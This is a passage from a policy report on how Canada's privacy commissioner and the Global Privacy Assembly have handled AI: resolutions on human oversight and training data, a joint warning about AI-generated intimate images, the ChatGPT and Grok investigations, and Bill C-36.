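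They also accepted that people often can't see how an AI system reaches a decision. They wanted organisations to design systems so that overseers and affected people without technical training can understand the results. How far this is possible depends on the system, and an overseer may have to judge whether a result is plausible without knowing what produced it.

Access to information is a further problem. The overseer needs everything relevant to the decision, but should see no personal data beyond that. An organisation has to decide in advance what is relevant, and may leave out the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

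The largest gap is in the evidence. The members named automation bias and anchoring as risks, but they cited no research on how often human overseers catch an AI system's errors, or on which of the recommended measures help them catch more. Most of the six considerations are plausible, since an overseer with no time or authority can hardly correct much, but having plenty of both doesn't guarantee that an overseer will correct most errors. An organisation would need results from its own tests to justify relying on human oversight as its main safeguard.

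### The resolution on training data

The Australian authority sponsored the second AI resolution in Seoul, and the OPC was one of 15 co-sponsors. The resolution concerns personal data used to train AI models, including during pre-training, the first stage on very large datasets, and fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks. The OPC did not mention its co-sponsorship in its announcement from Seoul, and nothing suggests that it played a leading role.

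The eight principles in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) largely repeat the nine of 2023, with accountability and privacy by design merged into one. The resolution adds that the assessment of a developer's legal basis for using public data must take account of people's reasonable expectations of privacy. Someone who posts on a public forum about an illness may expect other patients to read it, but a developer would now have to consider whether they also expect a company to train a chatbot on it.

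The members also gave more attention to secondary use, when an organisation collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. The new purpose must be compatible with the original one, or the person must consent, or the law must authorise it. For example, a social network that stores photographs so that its users can share them with friends can't train an image model on them just because it already has them. It must show that one of the three conditions applies and that the use is consistent with what its users would reasonably expect.

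A newer concern is distillation, in which a developer uses one model's output to train another. The developer may obtain personal data this way without collecting it from the people concerned or from a website. The members noted "with concern" that this was happening without an appropriate legal basis, but they raised it only in the preamble and did not explain how a developer should check for personal data in another model's output.

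Some additions are practical. Developers should consider whether they can train a model with less personal data or none. They should tell people which categories of data they use, where the data came from, how long they keep it and who else receives it. Where national law provides for it, people should be able to object to the use of their data as well as ask for its deletion, though what deletion means for a trained model remained unclear.

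In other ways the 2025 text is weaker, with fewer firm conditions for developers. In 2023 the Global Privacy Assembly allowed training on personal data only after an impact assessment. The new resolution mentions such assessments as an example of what developers should do for high-risk projects. It also omits the duty to establish that a system is legal and safe before launch, and the call for external audits. These omissions don't cancel the earlier demands, because members reaffirmed their commitment to enforce the law in line with the 2023 principles.

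In 2023 the members had called on one another to coordinate enforcement, and in Seoul they resolved to do it, so that developers would face a consistent standard across countries. They acknowledged that privacy authorities have limited resources compared with the companies they regulate, which is a good reason to share the work. But they again set out no procedure for choosing cases or dividing them up.

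The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) abstained on both AI resolutions. Neither text gives its reason, and the Future of Privacy Forum found no other abstention in the public documents. Linkomies noted that the FTC has represented the United States in the Assembly since 2010. The 2023 resolution on generative AI records no abstention by the FTC. The members' report of the closed session was still a draft in January 2026, awaiting adoption at the next annual meeting. Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) confirms that this meeting took place in Brussels that November. The FTC's abstention did not affect whether the resolutions passed, but it matters more for enforcement, because many of the largest AI developers are American and the other members can't assume that the FTC will apply the standard they agreed on.

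## Joint statements, investigations and the 2026 Assembly

Data protection authorities can warn AI companies together with little more than a signed statement, but investigating a company together requires staff, compatible laws and permission to share evidence. Since 2023 Dufresne's office has agreed on AI principles with many foreign regulators, and in 2026 it joined 60 other authorities in a warning about AI-generated images. But it investigated ChatGPT with three provincial regulators, and apparently investigated Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, alone. The Assembly's 2023 call to coordinate enforcement does not seem to have led to any cross-border investigation of an AI company involving his office.

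### The enforcement working group

When the Assembly's members met in Bermuda and called for coordinated enforcement, they already had a working group for it. The International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group (the enforcement working group) became permanent after the 2019 conference. Its five co-chairs are the OPC and the authorities of Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway, and their mandate runs until December 2026, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025).

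The group mainly connects its members, who meet in closed sessions to discuss current concerns and look for opportunities to cooperate. It also keeps a map of cases with cross-border effects and a handbook on joint work, which the OPC promotes to other authorities. One closed session in the group's 2022–23 working year dealt with ChatGPT, so members had discussed the product before they adopted the generative AI resolution.

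The group went furthest on data scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. In August 2023 twelve members called on social media companies and other websites to protect the personal data they host from scrapers. After the group talked to social media companies about what they were doing, sixteen authorities, including the OPC, published a concluding statement with more detailed guidance in October 2024. They told companies to follow privacy law when they use personal information to develop large language models, even if it comes from their own platforms, as users' posts on a social network do.

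This went further than a warning, because the regulators went back to the companies and revised their guidance afterwards, but it fell short of an investigation because they did not rule on whether any particular company had broken the law. The work began two months before the Bermuda meeting, so the 2023 resolution can't have prompted it. In the year to July 2025, the group held one closed session, on age verification and the recommender systems that select what users see. It listed no joint investigation of an AI company among its achievements.

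### The G7 and the Ottawa roundtable

The OPC also works on AI with the G7's data protection authorities. They met in Rome from 9 to 11 October 2024 and issued two statements on AI, one about children and the other about the authorities' role in fostering trustworthy AI. They also adopted a document on promoting enforcement cooperation, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *International Conferences* page. A toolkit on AI in the public sector followed on 15 October.

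The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also lists a statement of 11 February 2025 among the texts it has issued with partners. The statement covered data governance, the rules and procedures by which organisations manage data, and its stated aim was to encourage AI that is innovative and protects privacy. Like the Rome statements, it is an agreement on principles.

Dufresne hosted the next G7 roundtable in Ottawa on 18 and 19 June 2025. The authorities issued a communiqué and a statement on responsible innovation and children's privacy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) also published a declaration of cooperation with France's CNIL and a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's privacy regulator. The agreements may matter more for enforcement than the communiqué. If they resemble the OPC's 2023 memorandum with the Philippines, they give officials a procedure for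 exchanging information about a case but don't require anyone to open one.

The G7 authorities have twice taken up an AI topic shortly before the Assembly did, starting with generative AI in 2023. In June 2026, at a roundtable hosted by the CNIL, they discussed agentic AI, smart glasses and ways of checking users' ages, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada strengthens international cooperation* (2026). The Assembly adopted a resolution on agentic AI five months later. This doesn't prove that the G7 sets the Assembly's agenda, since most of the G7 regulators also sit in the Assembly and would notice a new technology at about the same time in either group. But a small group can probably agree on a text faster than the whole Assembly.

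### The warning about AI-generated images

On 23 February 2026, the OPC took part in its largest joint action on AI so far. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* (2026), 61 authorities expressed concern about AI systems that generate realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. They were particularly worried about generators built into popular social media platforms. People had used such tools to make intimate images and defamatory depictions of real individuals, and the authorities feared that children could be bullied or exploited.

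The signatories named no company, but their description fits Grok. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, news organisations reported that the chatbot had generated and published millions of sexually explicit deepfake images of real people. The OPC opened its own case on 15 January, more than five weeks before the joint statement. Open investigations may be one reason the signatories avoided naming X.

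They set out four principles for organisations that develop or use these systems:

- **Safeguards:** prevent the misuse of personal information and the creation of non-consensual intimate images and other harmful material, above all where it depicts children.
- **Transparency:** explain what the system can do, what safeguards it has, which uses are acceptable and what happens to people who misuse it.
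- **Removal:** give people an effective and accessible way to have harmful content taken down, and respond to their requests rapidly.
- **Children:** add stronger protections for them, and provide clear information suited to their age as well as information for parents, guardians and teachers.

Suppose a student uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks a chatbot for a nude version. The safeguards should block the request. If they fail, the classmate should be able to have the image removed quickly. The signatories did not say how often safeguards may fail, how many hours count as "rapidly", or who should deal with copies on other websites. They also reminded organisations that making such images can be a crime in many countries, so the classmate may also have recourse under criminal law.

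The principles are easier to apply than much of the 2023 generative AI resolution because they concern one kind of harm. They also apply mainly to the companies that can prevent it. A platform that runs its own image generator can itself change the filter, terms of use and removal procedure.

The signatories promised less about their own conduct, saying that they "aim to share information" on their approaches, which can include enforcement, as far as their laws allow. The Guernsey authority, the ODPA, used stronger wording in *Guernsey joins international data protection authorities*, writing that the co-signatories "commit to sharing information". Neither version obliges anyone to investigate.

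The enforcement working group, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) co-chaired, coordinated the statement. Guernsey provided the secretariat. It isn't clear who proposed or wrote the text. In *Global joint statement by data protection and privacy authorities on AI-generated imagery* (2026), the OPC said only that Dufresne had "joined" 60 counterparts. Dufresne said in the same document that regulators were "working together to address this growing phenomenon" and singled out the potential harm to children.

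Each authority signed the statement for itself, not on behalf of the Assembly, and the 61 signatures amount to fewer than half of the Assembly's membership. The regulators of Alberta, British Columbia, Newfoundland and Labrador, and Quebec signed alongside Dufresne. Ontario's did not, although it had co-sponsored the two AI resolutions of 2023 and the one on human oversight. The national authorities of five G7 countries signed, but those of Japan and the United States did not. The American absence matters most for enforcement, as it did when the US Federal Trade Commission abstained in Seoul, because X is an American company.

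### The ChatGPT and Grok investigations

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) investigated ChatGPT together with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. They published their findings on 6 May 2026, according to the OPC's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The case was already open in June 2023, nearly three years earlier.

The four offices examined whether OpenAI had complied with federal and provincial law when it collected, used and disclosed Canadians' personal information. They concentrated on ChatGPT's early models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*. OpenAI made commitments for the future, and the regulators announced that the investigation had led to better protection for Canadians. Dufresne said he expected the findings to influence the design of other AI products,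 according to his office. But OpenAI had replaced the early models several times by May 2026, so the findings were more useful as a guide to its later products than as a remedy for the original launch.

The Grok case moved much faster than the ChatGPT case. Dufresne initiated two complaints, one against X Corp., which runs X, and one against xAI, which developed Grok (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). He published his findings on 11 June 2026, less than five months later. The question was narrower, and the OPC didn't have to agree on its conclusions with three other regulators.

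He found that both companies had broken PIPEDA by launching the image generator without appropriate safeguards. Dufresne (2026) noted in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* that researchers had estimated Grok was at one point producing well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour. After the problem became public, the companies added safeguards and procedures for removing images. They also promised to improve how they anticipate privacy problems in new products, and to report regularly to the OPC on whether their safeguards work.

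Dufresne called these measures "encouraging" but said the companies should have put them in place before the launch. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that xAI had accepted only some of the OPC's recommendations and that the violation was continuing. The companies changed the product under pressure, but the OPC could not order them to make the remaining changes.

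The Grok finding rests on the same idea as the February warning, whose signatories wanted companies to have robust safeguards "from the outset". In Bermuda, the Assembly's members had similarly said that developers must establish that a system is legal and safe before launch. But Dufresne's legal basis came from PIPEDA, not from the agreement of 61 regulators, and his case began before they published their statement. He didn't mention the Assembly or any foreign partner in his statement on the findings.

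The link between the Assembly and the ChatGPT case is also weak. The enforcement working group had discussed ChatGPT, and the OPC may have learned something from those discussions that helped its investigation. But there is no sign that the group chose the case, divided up the work or contributed to the findings, and the regulators who ran the investigation were all Canadian.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) can investigate jointly with a foreign regulator when both want to. It did so with the British authority in the case of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, as the OPC noted when Dufresne became Chair. Canadian law therefore does not entirely prevent a joint investigation of an AI company. More likely reasons for the lack of one are that several regulators had already opened their own cases on ChatGPT, and that a regulator facing an urgent problem such as Grok may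 not want to wait for a partner.

### The Brussels meeting

Dufresne has argued publicly for closer cooperation on AI. He said at a symposium that regulators "must all work together" across countries and areas of regulation, according to *OPC's Dufresne touts new age assurance guides, teases AI enforcement updates*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. As Chair, he has a say in how the Assembly organises itself for such cooperation, but he can't tell its members which companies to investigate.

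Dufresne's report to members in the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter* (2026) was mostly about running the organisation. The Executive Committee had set up four sub-committees, on strategy, accreditation, the choice of hosts and financial auditing. The strategy sub-committee will lead work with members on the Assembly's next strategic plan. The secretariat had also opened a members' website for draft resolutions and other documents. These changes could make the Assembly work better, but he announced no joint investigation or new procedure for starting one.

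The 48th annual meeting took place in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Συμμετοχή Επιτρόπου Προστασίας Δεδομένων σε Διάσκεψη της Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). The organisers had moved it from Dubai, according to *One-on-one*, IAPP's interview with Dufresne. Under the published plan, he and the Executive Committee were to host the closed session on the first two days. Members adopted resolutions on subjects including agentic AI and AI in education.

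Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, often by using other software on a person's behalf. In April 2026, Dufresne said that the human oversight resolution would have "increasing relevance in the context of Agentic AI" (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

The 2025 resolution is difficult to apply to such a system. Suppose an assistant with access to someone's email and calendar moves a medical appointment and tells the person's employer why. Oversight is effective only if a person can step in before the harm, which in this case happens when the employer reads the message. If the assistant asks for approval at every step, its user will soon approve everything without reading it. The 2025 suggestion to hold decisions above a certain level of risk would work better here. The assistant could change the calendar by itself but would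 need permission before disclosing health information. Someone would still have to decide in advance which actions are risky, and in a long task, many individually harmless steps can add up to a harmful result.

CNIL's *AI and Education* summarises the 11 principles of the education resolution. Many of them, such as a legal basis, limited purposes, security and privacy by design, also appear in the earlier texts. The members added that the child's best interests must be a primary consideration, and they included teachers and legal guardians among the people whose rights need protection.

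They also devoted a principle to procurement and data processing agreements. A school that uses an AI tutor can rarely inspect or change the system, so its best chance to find out what happens to pupils' data, and to set conditions, is before it signs the contract.

The members made six commitments on education: to raise awareness, encourage further guidelines, promote the resolution to policymakers, work with international and children's organisations, press for a legal framework, and share resources and good practice. They did not commit to investigating companies that sell AI to schools. The closest thing to joint enforcement that Guernsey Press reported from Brussels was the latest "sweep" by a separate body, the Global Privacy Enforcement Network. Guernsey's regulator presented the results of this coordinated check on children's privacy, which the network had last carried out a decade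 earlier.

No available account shows that the OPC sponsored either AI resolution. The CNIL chairs the Assembly's working group on digital education, so the education resolution probably began there. Dufresne's position as Chair isn't evidence that his office wrote or sponsored the resolutions the members adopted.

### What Bill C-36 would change

Dufresne used both Canadian investigations to argue for stronger privacy law. When he announced the Grok findings on 11 June 2026, he asked for the power to issue binding orders and impose monetary penalties. He also wanted the law to require companies to build privacy into their products and assess the effects of high-risk activities. He welcomed separate legislation, introduced by the government the day before, that would set new requirements for social media and AI chatbot services.

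Bill C-36 followed four days later. It contains both enforcement powers he had asked for, but would give them to the new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Dufresne welcomed the powers and took no position on the transfer.

In the Grok case, a regulator with these powers could have ordered X and xAI to carry out the recommendations they rejected, and a refusal could have led to a penalty. Such a regulator would also be a more useful partner for foreign regulators. When the OPC investigates a company under PIPEDA together with a foreign regulator that can issue orders or fines, the OPC can do neither.

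But the transfer would split Canada's role in the Assembly. The OPC would oversee only government institutions and could presumably remain a member. The new commission would deal with companies such as OpenAI and X, so it would need to join the enforcement work too. It would probably qualify for membership, since supervising privacy law would be one of its main tasks. The two bodies would then have to share Canada's single vote. The OPC's cooperation agreements might also need to be replaced or amended before the commission could use them in cases against companies.

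None of this has happened yet. In November 2026 Dufresne was still planning to consult on surveillance pricing before developing his guidance, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026). The new commission would take over such work on companies if Parliament adopted the bill as written.
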